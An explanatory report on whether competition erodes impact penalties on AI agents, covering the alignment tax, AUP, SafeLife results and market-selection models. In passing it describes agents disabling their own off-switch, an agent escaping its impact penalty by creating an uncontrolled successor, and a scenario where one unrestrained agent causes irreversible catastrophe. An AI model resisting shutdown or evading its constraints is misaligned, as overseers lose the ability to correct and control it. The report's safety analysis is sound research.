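# Competitive selection against impact-penalized AI agents

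## What is an impact-penalized agent, and why might competition remove it?

An AI agent is a program that chooses and takes actions to complete a task, such as moving a box, booking a trip or fixing a piece of software. An impact-penalized agent is scored on its task but also loses points when its actions change the rest of the world. Researchers proposed this penalty because a designer cannot list in advance everything an agent should leave alone. However, an agent that limits its impact will sometimes do its task more slowly or less well than one that does not, and the firms, states and individuals who run agents compete with one another. Competition might therefore remove the cautious agents even if most people would prefer them. No known study has put penalized and unpenalized agents into competition in a real market, so the case for this rests on an argument, some mathematical models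 and evidence from related situations.

### How the penalty works

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) gives the standard example. A robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, because the straight path is quicker and breaking the vase doesn't reduce its reward. The designer could subtract points for breaking the vase, but the room also has electrical sockets, walls and many other things a robot might damage. The paper suggested subtracting points for "change to the environment" in general, and called this penalty an impact regularizer. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) found the early results promising for some types of side effect, with important challenges still open.

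In its general form the impact penalty is one subtraction:

total reward = task reward − λ × measured impact

The penalty weight λ (lambda) sets how strongly the penalty counts against the task. At zero there is no penalty. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) uses β for the weight in the same expression, and discusses the vase alongside a second case, in which an agent has to break eggs to make an omelette. A weighted penalty can protect the vase and still allow the omelette, whereas a flat ban on irreversible changes would forbid the omelette however much anyone wanted it.

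Suppose the direct route earns 10 points but breaks the vase, which the measure scores as 5 units of impact, while a slightly longer detour earns 9 points with no impact. The direct route then totals 10 − 5λ, so the agent takes the detour once λ exceeds 0.2. Suppose the omelette also earns 10 points and causes 5 units of impact in broken eggs, while doing nothing scores zero. The agent then cooks as long as λ stays below 2. Between 0.2 and 2, it spares the vase and still makes the omelette, as its designers hoped. Above 2, it does nothing and is useless to its owner.

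Even in the good range, the penalized robot collects 9 points on the box task while its rival collects 10, and the problem with competition starts with this gap. In this report, a restrained agent is one that runs with an impact penalty or a comparable limit on side effects, and an unconstrained agent is one of similar ability that runs without such a limit.

Measuring impact is harder than the formula suggests because designers must choose a baseline to measure change from. The obvious choice is the state of the world when the agent started. Krakovna and colleagues tested this baseline in a toy environment where a conveyor belt carries sushi towards a hungry customer. Eating is irreversible, so an agent penalized for departures from the starting state takes the dish off the belt. They also tried comparing the world with one in which the agent had never acted, this time rewarding the agent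 for rescuing a vase from a belt that would have smashed it. The agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase breaks in the comparison world. Their preferred baseline is what would have happened had the agent skipped only its latest action, with a forward projection to account for delayed effects. Designers must also choose a measure of the size of a change, such as how many future states it puts out of reach or, in a method called attainable utility preservation, how far it shifts the agent's ability to achieve other goals. A developer of unconstrained agents can skip all of this engineering.

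### The alignment tax

The lost point and the extra engineering are both examples of an alignment tax, AI researchers' term for the extra cost, delay or lost performance of a safer system compared with a less safe alternative. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry traces the phrase to a talk that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gave in San Francisco in August 2019. Christiano credited the idea to the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had made the underlying claim without the phrase in *aligning adds time*, a page that the Effective Altruism Forum's *alignment tax* entry dates to February 2017. Yudkowsky compared a careful project to build advanced AI with one that had the same ideas and similar computing power but cut every possible corner. He expected the careful project to take at least 50 percent longer or two years longer, whichever is less. He supported this by analogy with space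 probes, which need exceptional testing because no one can repair them after launch, and with NASA's nearly bug-free code, which cost a hundred times the usual amount per line. These analogies provide a reasonable prior for difficult engineering, but they don't measure any AI project, and he had in mind far more powerful systems than a robot with a box.

Jan Leike, who then led the safety team at OpenAI, gives a more useful breakdown for a market in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*.

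- **Performance tax.** The aligned model does worse on some capability. Leike converts the loss into money by asking how much extra computing would make it good. If the aligned model must answer every question twice and keep the better answer to match its rival, the tax is 100 percent.
- **Development tax.** Alignment takes researchers' time, computing power and payments to people who rate outputs. Leike's rough guess was that InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, cost 5 to 20 percent as much to develop as GPT-3 itself.
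- **Time-to-deployment tax.** The product ships later. Alignment training took OpenAI about nine months for GPT-3, and later about three, once the team could reuse its data and code.

None of these has to be large, or even positive. In an encyclopedia entry for the Alignment Forum, markovial and Dakara write that with no tax there is no reason to deploy the unaligned system, and with the maximum tax the aligned system is useless. Leike gives an example of a negative tax. Human raters preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size, so alignment improved the product in that comparison. But InstructGPT had learned to help its user, whereas an impact penalty often protects somebody else, which a customer has less reason to pay for.

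### The argument in five premises

The case that competition removes restrained agents needs five claims.

1. The penalty lowers what the agent achieves at its task.
2. Some rivals run agents without it.
3. Their advantage brings them customers, capital or power.
4. Those who lose copy the winners or disappear.
5. Trust, liability and regulation do not offset the advantage.

If all five hold, voluntary restraint erodes. Voluntary restraint here means caution that no law or contract requires of the developer who builds the system or the deployer who uses it. This process is a form of selection, in which some agents become more common because people copy, buy or fund them more than others.

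Leike gives most of the reasoning for the first three premises, writing about language models. If several companies start from models of equal ability and one model incurs a performance tax on some capability, customers who care about that capability have a reason to move to a competitor. Switching is easy when the product is a model that software calls over the internet, and he thought even a 10 percent tax might be prohibitive, which is about how much the robot lost by taking its detour. As an example, he cites OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with conservative safeguards that blocked some legitimate uses, while Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer and were adopted more widely. Leike calls this only a correlation, because the products differed in other ways too. The safeguards were also limits on which pictures users could make, so the case resembles competition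 over impact penalties only in that caution made the product less useful.

He also points out, though the five premises leave this out, that even a developer with no rivals has a reason to avoid the tax, because a weaker model is worth less to customers and each day of delay loses revenue. Some erosion could therefore happen without competition. Rivals make the tax unsustainable even for a developer who would willingly have accepted it.

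Premise 4 covers two different outcomes. A developer that copies the winners by lowering λ can raise it again if conditions change, but a bankrupt developer can't. There is also theoretical reason to doubt that selection leaves only the agents that score highest on the task. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models agents that choose in each situation between an action that serves the task and one that respects a rule of conduct. If every copy of an agent takes the task action, the whole lineage disappears the first time the environment rewards conduct instead. A lineage that splits its copies between the two actions can survive both kinds of environment. The model doesn't include an impact penalty, and splitting helps restrained agents only if the environment sometimes rewards conduct. Premise 5 assumes that this won't happen often enough to save them.

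### Where the argument was first made about impact measures

Alex Turner, who developed attainable utility preservation, raised the competitive worry himself. Oliver Habryka had recommended a grant for Turner's research but wrote that he thought work on impact measures was very unlikely to bring much progress on the core problems of alignment. Turner responded by posting a question on the forum LessWrong, *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, in or soon after March 2019 (one reply quotes a newsletter from that month). He started the discussion by spending a timed five minutes listing his own reasons. He said he either agreed with them or thought a sensible critic could raise them, so they are not a considered forecast.

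One item on the list combines premises 1 and 3. Competitive and social pressures give people an incentive to cut corners on safety measures, especially those that add overhead. Turner named three kinds of overhead, which fit Leike's categories fairly well: extra computation, time to implement the measure, and longer training if developers start with a very timid agent and gradually loosen its constraints.

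Turner described a more drastic scenario, in which people know how to build powerful AI but not how to align it, and rely on low-impact agents while they look for a way to a stable future. In that world, he wrote, the first person to set the agent's aggressiveness too high (λ too low), or to discard the measure altogether, "ends the game". This argument doesn't need premises 3 and 4, because one defector is enough, even if nobody loses customers or copies a winner. But it holds only if the defector's agent is powerful enough to do irreversible damage alone. For weaker agents, the case depends on the slower argument about market share.

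Turner also quoted a comment by Christiano that questions whether low impact is the right target. Christiano expected AI to make the world change faster and people to gradually lose control of events, which later writers call gradual disempowerment. People wouldn't pause to regain control because they wouldn't believe that everyone else would give them time. He thought low impact suits a different situation, where people have the technology to transform the world quickly but "have all decided not to", and so mainly fear doing it by accident. He called that situation coherent but quite unlikely and without precedent, though he allowed that someone very pessimistic about other approaches might see it as the best hope. If Christiano is right, an impact penalty helps people carry out an agreement to hold back but doesn't help them reach one.

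The replies mostly discussed whether the penalty would make the agent much less useful. One commenter feared that a measure with no human values in it would respond mainly to things like the positions of air molecules. If it could not distinguish effects people consider small from those they consider large, it would penalize both, and making the agent safe would greatly reduce its capability. Another reply quoted Rohin Shah, the newsletter's author, who expected a strong tradeoff between usefulness and the combination of safety and independence from human values. A further reply suggested that an AI that is safe only because of attainable utility preservation could not safely do ordinary jobs such as inventing a better widget, and that people would have to reserve it for reducing the risk of human extinction. On that view, the agent would have almost no market for competitors to take.

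These predictions came from reasoning. The commenter who worried about air molecules asked for tests in environments richer than small grids. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) ran one in a large video-game world in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, and the penalty did not reduce reward on most tasks. They still warned that where the penalty does lower performance, developers may have an incentive to "cut corners" on safety for competitive advantage.

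### Who bears the side effect

Amodei and colleagues described avoiding side effects as a stand-in for avoiding negative externalities, which is what people really care about. An externality is a cost that falls on someone other than the party whose action causes it. Not every side effect is one. If a robot breaks a vase, the effect is on the user if the vase belongs to the robot's owner, but on an identifiable third party if it belongs to a neighbour. Other effects are diffuse, spread over many people and years. Turner and colleagues mention recommendation systems that radicalize their users. Much of the harm from those would reach people who never used the system and could not trace the harm back to it.

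Whether premise 5 holds depends on this distinction. Let c be what the penalty costs the deployer, b what the deployer gains from customers' trust and from avoiding lawsuits and fines, and H the total harm the penalty prevents, whoever would have suffered it. People as a whole are better off with the penalty when H is greater than c, but the deployer has a commercial reason to keep it only when b is greater than c. The argument for erosion concerns cases where c is larger than b but smaller than H.

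If a robot breaks its owner's vase, b may be close to H, because the owner buys a different robot next time. If it breaks a neighbour's vase, the neighbour has to complain or sue before the deployer bears any loss. When the harm is spread across many people, each victim loses little and knows little about it, so b can be near zero even when H is enormous. An incentive to avoid one class of side effect may therefore not apply to another, and evidence that customers like careful agents does not show whether anyone will pay to protect strangers.

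Theoretical work on competition among AI systems shows the same division. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) presents conditions under which a user who consults many differently misaligned models can do as well as with a single perfectly aligned one. The conditions could hold if, for instance, every provider aims at the user's goals and each misses in a different direction. The result offers the neighbour no comparable protection, because the providers are not aiming at the neighbour's goals.

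*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) comes closer to the case of outsiders. In its model, an aligned AI system spends some of its resources on a service to humans, while a self-directed one spends everything on making more copies of itself. If the service makes humanity as a whole better off, every family of AI systems shares the gain, but only the helpful ones give up resources to provide it. Alignment can spread only if humans specifically reward the systems that helped. Lo and Zhao's main example is repair. Systems that share the same technology may all fail together, and people may choose to restore the ones that served them well. If people can't identify those systems accurately enough, selection favours no alignment at all. Once AI systems can restore themselves easily enough, even perfect accuracy doesn't make selection favour alignment.

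In Lo and Zhao's model, people can free-ride on others' efforts to reward well-behaved AI systems. Working out which systems behaved well takes effort, and the benefits go partly to people who made none, so selection can erode the human habit of checking. The model concerns a service that an AI system provides, whereas an impact-penalized agent mostly avoids doing damage. Avoided damage is probably harder to reward accurately, because a neighbour whose vase was not broken has no particular reason to find out which robot avoided it.

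## How much performance does an impact penalty cost?

The argument's first premise is that an impact penalty lowers an agent's task performance. Researchers have measured this effect in small game worlds and, more recently, the effect of related restraints on language-model agents. The results range from an 11 percent gain in reward to an almost total collapse in performance. Much of that variation comes from how each penalty defines impact.

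### What attainable utility preservation charges for

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, gave this formula for attainable utility preservation (AUP), the measure based on the agent's ability to achieve other goals:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

SCALE(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Here s is the current state of the world, a is the action the agent is considering, R is the ordinary task reward and ∅ means doing nothing for one step. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random and unrelated to the task. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could collect on auxiliary goal i if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as possible, with later rewards counting slightly less. PENALTY adds up the changes in Qᵢ over all the auxiliary goals, and the vertical bars make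 gains and losses in ability count equally. SCALE is the total reward the agent could collect on those goals if it first waited one step. Dividing by SCALE makes the result independent of the units of the auxiliary rewards.

Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, on which the agent could collect 4 and 6 points if it waited. An action lowers the first to 3 and raises the second to 8. PENALTY is then 1 + 2 = 3 and SCALE is 4 + 6 = 10, so the action reduces the agent's reward by 0.3λ. The 2019 experiments used λ = 0.67 by default and gave 1 point for finishing the task, so the reduction there would be about 0.2 points.

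Random goals work because breaking a machine or spilling paint interferes with many goals, probably including the one the designer should have written down. The 2019 paper tested this in five small grid worlds, each with one tempting side effect. An AUP agent that could plan ahead reached the best outcome in all five, and an ordinary agent did so in two. In one world, the agent could reach its goal only by disabling its own off-switch. The best outcome there was to accept shutdown and leave the task unfinished, so the AUP agent earned no task reward. That counts as lost performance, even though an owner might well want it.

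Stepwise relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues proposed, charges only for losses:

impact = average over all states x of max(0, reach of x from the baseline − reach of x from the current state)

A state's reachability is 1 if the world is already in that state, falls as the number of steps needed to get there grows, and is 0 if the agent can never get there. The baseline is the world in which the agent skipped its latest action. Breaking a vase makes every state with that vase intact unreachable, and breaking a hundred vases makes far more states unreachable, so the penalty grows with the damage. The exact calculation compares all pairs of states, so it is impractical for anything larger than a toy world.

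### From penalty weight to lost reward

An agent might have three options. A bold action earns 10 points of task reward and has an impact of 8, an ordinary action earns 7 and has an impact of 2, and doing nothing scores zero on both. With a penalty weight of λ, the bold action is worth 10 − 8λ and the ordinary one 7 − 2λ. The two are equal at λ = 0.5. Above that weight, the agent switches to the ordinary action and loses 30 percent of its task reward. Above λ = 3.5, the ordinary action is worth less than zero, so the agent does nothing.

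The loss stays at 30 percent for λ between 0.5 and 3.5. A deployer therefore gains nothing by lowering λ from 3 to 1, but recovers all 3 points by lowering it from 0.6 to 0.4. The size of the loss depends on how good the next-best option is. If engineers find a version of the ordinary action that earns 9.5 points with the same impact of 2, the agent switches to it at a λ of about 0.08 and the loss is only 5 percent. Research on low-impact methods that perform better can therefore reduce the loss even if nobody improves the penalty itself.

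An error in the impact measure can keep the agent from ever choosing the ordinary action. Suppose the measure wrongly scores that action at 8, the same as the bold one. The ordinary action is then worth 7 − 8λ, which is less than the bold action at every weight, so the agent acts boldly until λ reaches 1.25 and then stops acting. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, a review of these methods, discuss starting with a weight so high that the agent does nothing and lowering it until the agent does its job. They warn that this works only if there is a safe and effective range between the two extremes, and in this example there is none. They also consider it safer to overestimate impact than to underestimate it, though overestimating lowers performance.

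For an agent that always finds its best option, a heavier penalty can never raise task reward. Let it choose an option with reward R₁ and impact I₁ at weight λ₁, and one with R₂ and I₂ at a higher weight λ₂. Each choice is best at its own weight, so:

R₁ − λ₁I₁ ≥ R₂ − λ₁I₂

R₂ − λ₂I₂ ≥ R₁ − λ₂I₁

Adding the two lines gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(I₁ − I₂) ≥ 0, so impact cannot go up when the weight does. The first line then gives R₁ − R₂ ≥ λ₁(I₁ − I₂) ≥ 0, so task reward cannot go up either. It can stay the same if the best option already has low impact. Any real gain in task reward must occur because the agent optimizes imperfectly, which matters for the SafeLife results below.

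The penalty weight λ is hard to compare between systems. In the 2019 grid worlds, reaching the goal ended the episode, after which the agent could achieve nothing on any auxiliary goal. PENALTY then equalled SCALE, so finishing the task earned 1 − λ, and the agent never finished when λ was above 1. If the goal had been worth 10 points, the limit would have been 10, so two developers who both report a weight of 0.5 may be running agents with very different amounts of restraint.

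### Why growth itself may carry a charge

Better measures and better alternatives would reduce the losses described so far. AUP may also cause a loss that neither can remove, because it penalizes gains in the agent's own ability. If an action doubles what the agent could achieve on every auxiliary goal, PENALTY equals SCALE and the agent loses λ in reward. It would lose the same amount for an action that left it unable to achieve any of them.

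Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli penalize gains in what an agent can achieve because of shutdown, though they admit this looks odd at first, since nobody minds an agent becoming better at the right goal. An agent that has been switched off can achieve nothing, so if it expects to be switched off, hiding somewhere in the factory counts as a gain. A penalty on losses alone would let it hide without penalty. Krakovna and colleagues found this in a test with an off-switch. When they compared the world with one in which the agent had never acted, agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch under both measures, and agents also penalized for gains left it alone. Krakovna and colleagues also noted that penalizing gains can hinder desirable change more than penalizing losses does.

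Firms grow by acquiring resources, customers and bargaining power. For an agent that does the buying for a small shop, cash in an account it controls, a list of loyal customers and an exclusive deal with a supplier would each help with almost any goal, so AUP penalizes acquiring them. A rival shop's unconstrained agent faces no such penalty. Naiff and Goel count AUP's incentive not to amass power as a bonus, which it is for safety, but in a market it penalizes the moves by which one firm gets ahead of another. A more accurate measure wouldn't help, because it would only detect those gains more reliably. Relative reachability would let the shop grow without this penalty, but the off-switch test shows what a designer may give up by choosing it.

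The size of the penalty would depend on who holds the resources. AUP tracks what the agent can do, and its owner can grow richer without the agent becoming more capable. If the cash sits in an account that only the shopkeeper can use, the agent's attainable utility may hardly change. The shop could then grow with a restrained agent, although having a person approve each payment would be slower. The agent might also escape the penalty and much of the restraint it imposes. Naiff and Goel describe an argument by Stuart Armstrong that an agent can get around a limit on its own gains by creating a second agent that it doesn't control, whose gains don't count towards the first agent's penalty.

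These points are inferences from the formula. Researchers have tested AUP in grid worlds and games without money, customers or rivals, so those tests don't measure how much a growing business would lose.

### What happened in SafeLife

The early measurements come from SafeLife, a test environment based on Conway's Game of Life and described in *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019). In Conway's game, cells on a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive, so a small disturbance can spread a long way. The SafeLife agent earns points for building patterns in marked areas or removing unwanted red ones, and then must reach an exit. It earns nothing for green patterns, and damage to them counts as the side effect. SafeLife is therefore a reasonable model of harm that an agent's user doesn't feel.

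The 2019 version used a simple penalty of λ for each cell that differed from its starting state. The table gives results from Wainwright and Eckersley's benchmark levels. The score is a share of the maximum possible, except in the navigation task, where it is the share of levels the agent completed. Damage is scaled so that 1 is the maximum possible. The game stopped an agent after about 1,000 steps.

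| Task | λ | Score | Steps | Damage to green patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build, static world | 0 | 48% | 499 | 0.35 |
| | 1.0 | 42% | 773 | 0.21 |
| | 2.0 | 27% | 978 | 0.13 |
| Remove, static world | 0 | 76% | 69 | 0.27 |
| | 1.0 | 70% | 153 | 0.19 |
| | 2.0 | 53% | 562 | 0.10 |
| Build, random growth | 0 | 48% | 867 | 0.27 |
| | 1.0 | 29% | 996 | 0.23 |
| | 1.5 | 3% | 1,001 | 0.07 |
| Remove, random growth | 0 | 76% | 131 | 0.28 |
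| | 1.0 | 29% | 998 | 0.10 |
| | 1.5 | 1% | 1,001 | 0.01 |
| Navigate to exit | 0 | 64% | 473 | 0.62 |
| | 0.1 | 6.7% | 968 | 0.65 |
| | 0.2 | 3.4% | 980 | 0.75 |

Wainwright and Eckersley concluded that the penalty "almost always reduces agent performance". In the static worlds, an agent removing patterns at λ = 1 loses about 8 percent of its score and does about 30 percent less damage, but takes more than twice as many steps. A customer who pays by the hour would notice the extra steps before the lower score.

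In the worlds with random growth, the penalty nearly destroyed performance because it measured change from the starting state, so it penalized the agent for new cells that appeared regardless of what it did. In the removal task with random growth, even λ = 0.5 raised disruption of the growing yellow patterns from 0.09 to 0.91, because the agent tried to remove the new growth and restore the original board. The result was even worse in the navigation task, where the agent lost nearly all its ability to reach the exit and did no less damage, though the unpenalized agent already found that task hard and often got stuck in loops. Because the penalty was crude, these results are weak evidence about how much a good one would reduce performance.

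Turner and colleagues ran AUP in SafeLife the following year, on four tasks, with a single random auxiliary goal. They compared it with an agent trained with the same algorithm, PPO, but no penalty. On an easy building task, AUP overtook the unpenalized agent on reward and caused 28 percent as many side effects. In the building task with random growth, where the 2019 penalty had done badly, AUP earned 111 percent of the unpenalized agent's reward with 39 percent of the side effects, and finished in two-thirds of the time. On an easy removal task, it matched the unpenalized agent's reward but prevented only a quarter of the side effects. In a static world more crowded with green cells, it earned less reward, took about 780 steps per episode compared with the unpenalized agent's 472, and still caused 63 percent as many side effects.

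So AUP didn't reduce performance on three of the four tasks. But the penalty weight was low, rising to only 0.1 during training. At 0.5 the agent grew more cautious, and at higher weights it stopped moving. In a separate round of tests on the easy building task, AUP earned 98 percent of the unpenalized reward but caused just over half of the side effects, a good deal more than the 28 percent in the main comparison. The results depended quite heavily on which random worlds the agents trained in, and Turner and colleagues scored the agents in those same worlds. On the easy building task, an unpenalized agent with a different algorithm, DQN, learned more slowly but ended up with more reward than AUP, and a competitor can choose whichever unpenalized method works best. AUP also took about 8 hours of GPU time per run against 6 for PPO, which is a small disadvantage in development.

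A penalty can never increase a perfect optimizer's task reward, and Wainwright and Eckersley had speculated that avoiding side effects must reduce performance. Turner and colleagues replied in their 2020 paper that this may be true of optimal behaviour but need not be true of learned behaviour. They suspected that the penalty acted as reward shaping, extra feedback that happens to guide training in a useful direction. AUP agents learned faster once the penalty switched on, which supports this hypothesis. If it is right, the 11 percent gain was possible because the training method had room for improvement, and better training could give the unpenalized agent the same gain.

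### Language-model agents in 2026

The agents that firms now deploy mostly consist of a language model that calls software tools, for example to look up a booking or issue a refund. Developers usually restrain them with guardrails, which are checks that block particular actions. Unlike an impact penalty, which makes high-impact actions less rewarding without forbidding them, a guardrail in effect sets λ to infinity for the actions on a list and to zero for everything else. Evidence about guardrails is therefore only indirect evidence about impact penalties, and relying on it probably means underestimating how much performance a penalty would sacrifice.

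Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, studied symbolic guardrails, which are fixed rules in ordinary code rather than a second AI model that judges whether an action looks safe. In their example, an airline agent can wrongly cancel a flight the customer has already taken, because the rule against it appears only in the agent's written instructions. A symbolic guardrail would check the flight's status and refuse the cancellation. In three benchmarks with explicit rules, they found that these guardrails could enforce 74 percent of the safety and security requirements. Simple checks were enough for 95 percent of those.

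When the rules appeared only in the instructions, agents broke the enforceable ones in 20 to 78 percent of tasks. The guardrails eliminated a large class of these violations, and task completion stayed the same or improved. Hong and colleagues suggest that a blocked agent gets clear feedback and tries something else instead of finishing with the wrong result. This is good evidence against the common complaint that guardrails make agents less useful in the setting they studied, where an agent has a narrow job and a short list of tools.

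But the forbidden actions were mostly ones the operator never wanted. Cancelling a flight that has already been flown is a failure at the airline's own task, so the airline loses nothing by blocking it. An impact penalty also discourages actions that succeed at the task but harm something else, like the bold action worth 10 points. Guardrails also don't prevent side effects that nobody listed. A rule about flown flights wouldn't stop the same agent from flooding a hotel's booking desk with thousands of messages to secure one room. Hong and colleagues found that 85 percent of the 80 agent benchmarks they reviewed gave no requirements precise enough to verify. The ones that did were all for agents with a specific, bounded job, so the small performance loss may not carry over to general-purpose agents.

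*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) tested a penalty modelled on AUP with a language-model agent playing two text adventures from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark. In *Pendragon Rising*, the agent kept 76 percent of the unpenalized reward at a middle setting. In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, the loosest setting did not measurably lower the score (55.5 points against 54.0), because ethical play often led to high rewards anyway, but the strictest setting lowered it to 39.5.

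### Are safer systems simply better products?

In *Against ubiquitous alignment taxes* (2023), Beren Millidge disputes the assumption that making AI safer must reduce its performance. Safer systems are often more useful, as InstructGPT was. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic also found that training language models to be helpful and harmless made small models worse at standard language tests, but large ones did as well or better, which they called an alignment bonus. If that pattern held for impact penalties, capable agents would perform at least as well with one as without, and competition would not select against them.

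Most of this evidence concerns effects that the user can see. Anthropic's models, like InstructGPT, learned to give answers that human raters liked. The airline guardrails protect the airline and its customers. Some of this safety comes simply from making models more capable. Hong and colleagues found that replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5, without changing the guardrails, cut the share of runs that broke a requirement from 52 to 20 percent on one benchmark. Developers have strong reason to fix such mistakes, since customers will complain if their bookings disappear.

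Caution can make even a user-facing product less useful to some users. Naiff and Goel describe ChatGPT's refusals as a form of low-impact behaviour, in which the system avoids the risk of harm by declining whole kinds of conversation, including some that certain users would value. They thought the benefit outweighed the loss, but a user who wanted one of those conversations might disagree, and can try another product.

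For effects the user doesn't feel, the best evidence for the objection is the 2020 SafeLife test. The agent got no reward for preserving the green patterns, yet on three tasks AUP protected some of them without reducing its reward. This is a counterexample to the claim that protecting strangers always reduces performance. But the test used small worlds and a low penalty weight, and the most likely explanation is that the penalty happened to help a particular algorithm learn. A developer who wanted only that benefit could switch the penalty off for the last part of training, which would remove much of the agent's restraint while preserving much of the speed.

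The neighbour's vase is a harder case. Going around it takes longer, and the robot's owner gains nothing from the detour. A capable robot might lose only seconds where a clumsy one loses minutes, so the performance loss could become very small, but training can't eliminate it. Whether the remaining loss is enough to make customers switch products depends on how closely they compare them and whether any will accept a slower robot to protect a neighbour's vase.

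## Can markets select against caution without anyone choosing to?

Suppose some customers do compare robots closely, and each month a few of them switch to the model that skips the detour because they want the box moved sooner. The maker of the careful robot sells a little less every month until it changes the design or closes. Caution has then become rarer, although nobody set out to remove it. The theory of selection, which economists borrowed from biology, gives the conditions under which this happens and a way to estimate how long it would take.

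### What selection needs

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions. Individuals differ, they pass their traits on to their successors, and those traits make some leave more successors than others. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), note that ordinary markets meet all three. Products vary, most new ones descend from older ones, and buyers' choices determine which lines continue. AI agents meet the conditions at several levels.

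| What competes | How it varies | How traits carry over | Why some spread further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model versions | Developers train some to weigh side effects more heavily than others | A new version reuses an older one's weights, data or code | Buyers pay for some, and developers retire the rest |
| Prompts and settings | One deployer sets λ at 2, another at 0.2 | Engineers copy a configuration that worked | Teams drop the ones that fail or cost too much |
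| Firms | Some insist on tests that others skip | Staff and routines stay from year to year, and rivals imitate them | Profitable firms expand and others close |
| Users' defaults | Some people approve each step, others let the agent run | People keep the setting they started with or copy a colleague's | Vendors ship the most popular setting to new users |

An impact penalty could disappear at any of these levels. The penalty weight λ is a single number in a configuration, so copies inherit it exactly, but an engineer can also set it to zero in a minute, which no animal can do with a gene. Boudry and Friederich stress this kind of difference from biological evolution. Firms borrow features from unrelated rivals and sometimes redesign a product from scratch, so AI systems don't form neat family trees. This borrowing can hurt or help restrained agents. A firm can drop its penalty after watching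 a rival succeed, long before it would have gone bankrupt. It can also copy whatever makes the rival fast without copying its carelessness, if its engineers can tell the two apart.

Market selection can work without any participant understanding it. The economist Armen Alchian argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) that firms face too much uncertainty to know which course will maximize their profits, but the ones that happen to make a profit survive and others imitate them. An economist can therefore predict which kind of firm will become common without assuming that any owner planned it. A firm with restrained agents could fail in this way even if no competitor had decided that restraint was a mistake.

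Andrei Shleifer, another economist, applied similar reasoning to morals in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (2004). An employer who hires children pays lower wages and can charge lower prices, so a rival who refuses on principle loses sales or starts hiring children too. This pressure affects employers who are no greedier than anyone else, though critics may blame greed. Shleifer was more hopeful about the long run, because competition also makes societies richer, and richer societies spend more on ethical conduct, through both purchases and enforcement. Restrained agents would benefit from that spending only if buyers or governments could identify them.

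### How quickly a small advantage spreads

Suppose unconstrained agents multiply r times as fast as restrained ones in every period, where multiplying means that people copy, buy or fund them. If they start with 1 percent of the market, there is one of them for every 99 restrained agents. After n periods there are rⁿ for every 99, so:

share of unconstrained agents = rⁿ / (rⁿ + 99)

The share reaches one half when rⁿ = 99, which gives n = ln 99 / ln r. With r = 1.05 that takes about 94 periods, and with r = 1.20 about 25. Overall market growth cancels out, so restrained agents can lose much of their share while their number is still rising.

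The early shift looks harmless. At r = 1.05, unconstrained agents hold only 9 percent of the market after 47 periods, halfway through the 94 they need to reach 50 percent. How many years this takes depends on what is competing. For a team that revises its prompts every week, 94 periods take less than two years. For a firm that replaces its model once a quarter, they take more than 23 years, and the rest of the market will probably have changed by then.

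The calculation assumes that r stays the same however common unconstrained agents become, that there are only two kinds of agent, that copies are exact, and that the market is large enough for chance differences to average out. It also assumes that nobody converts restrained agents into unconstrained ones. If deployers imitate successful rivals by switching off the penalty on 1 percent of the remaining restrained agents each period, the time to one half at r = 1.05 drops from 94 periods to about 32. But if lawsuits, bans or disappointed customers remove just under 5 percent of unconstrained agents each period, their advantage disappears.

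The hardest number to know is r. The box-moving robot earns 10 points without the penalty and 9 with it. If growth were proportional to task reward, r would be 1.11 and the careless robots would have half the market after about 44 periods. But if customers can't notice the difference, r is 1 and market shares don't change, and if they all buy whichever robot ranks first, r is enormous. No known study has measured r for restrained and unconstrained agents on sale in a real market.

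### Twenty agents in a simulated market

An experiment from October 2026 shows that selection can act on language models without anyone intending it. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) began each run with 20 agents working as an arithmetic service. All used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before each task. In each of 25 rounds, all the agents had to answer the same question, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936).

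Every agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market the researchers fined an agent 500 for a wrong answer. In the other they ignored errors and charged 1 unit for each token the agent wrote. Tokens are the small chunks of text by which AI companies bill. When an agent's balance fell below zero, the researchers removed it and picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random. They then had the model write a variation of that survivor's prompt, which they gave to a new agent.

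The agents got no feedback and had no memory, so none of them could have learned what the market paid for or planned anything. The model that rewrote the prompts had no information about the market either. In a neutral control without money, the researchers removed two agents at random each round and chose the parents of the replacements at random. They ran each condition ten times.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
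|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral control | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

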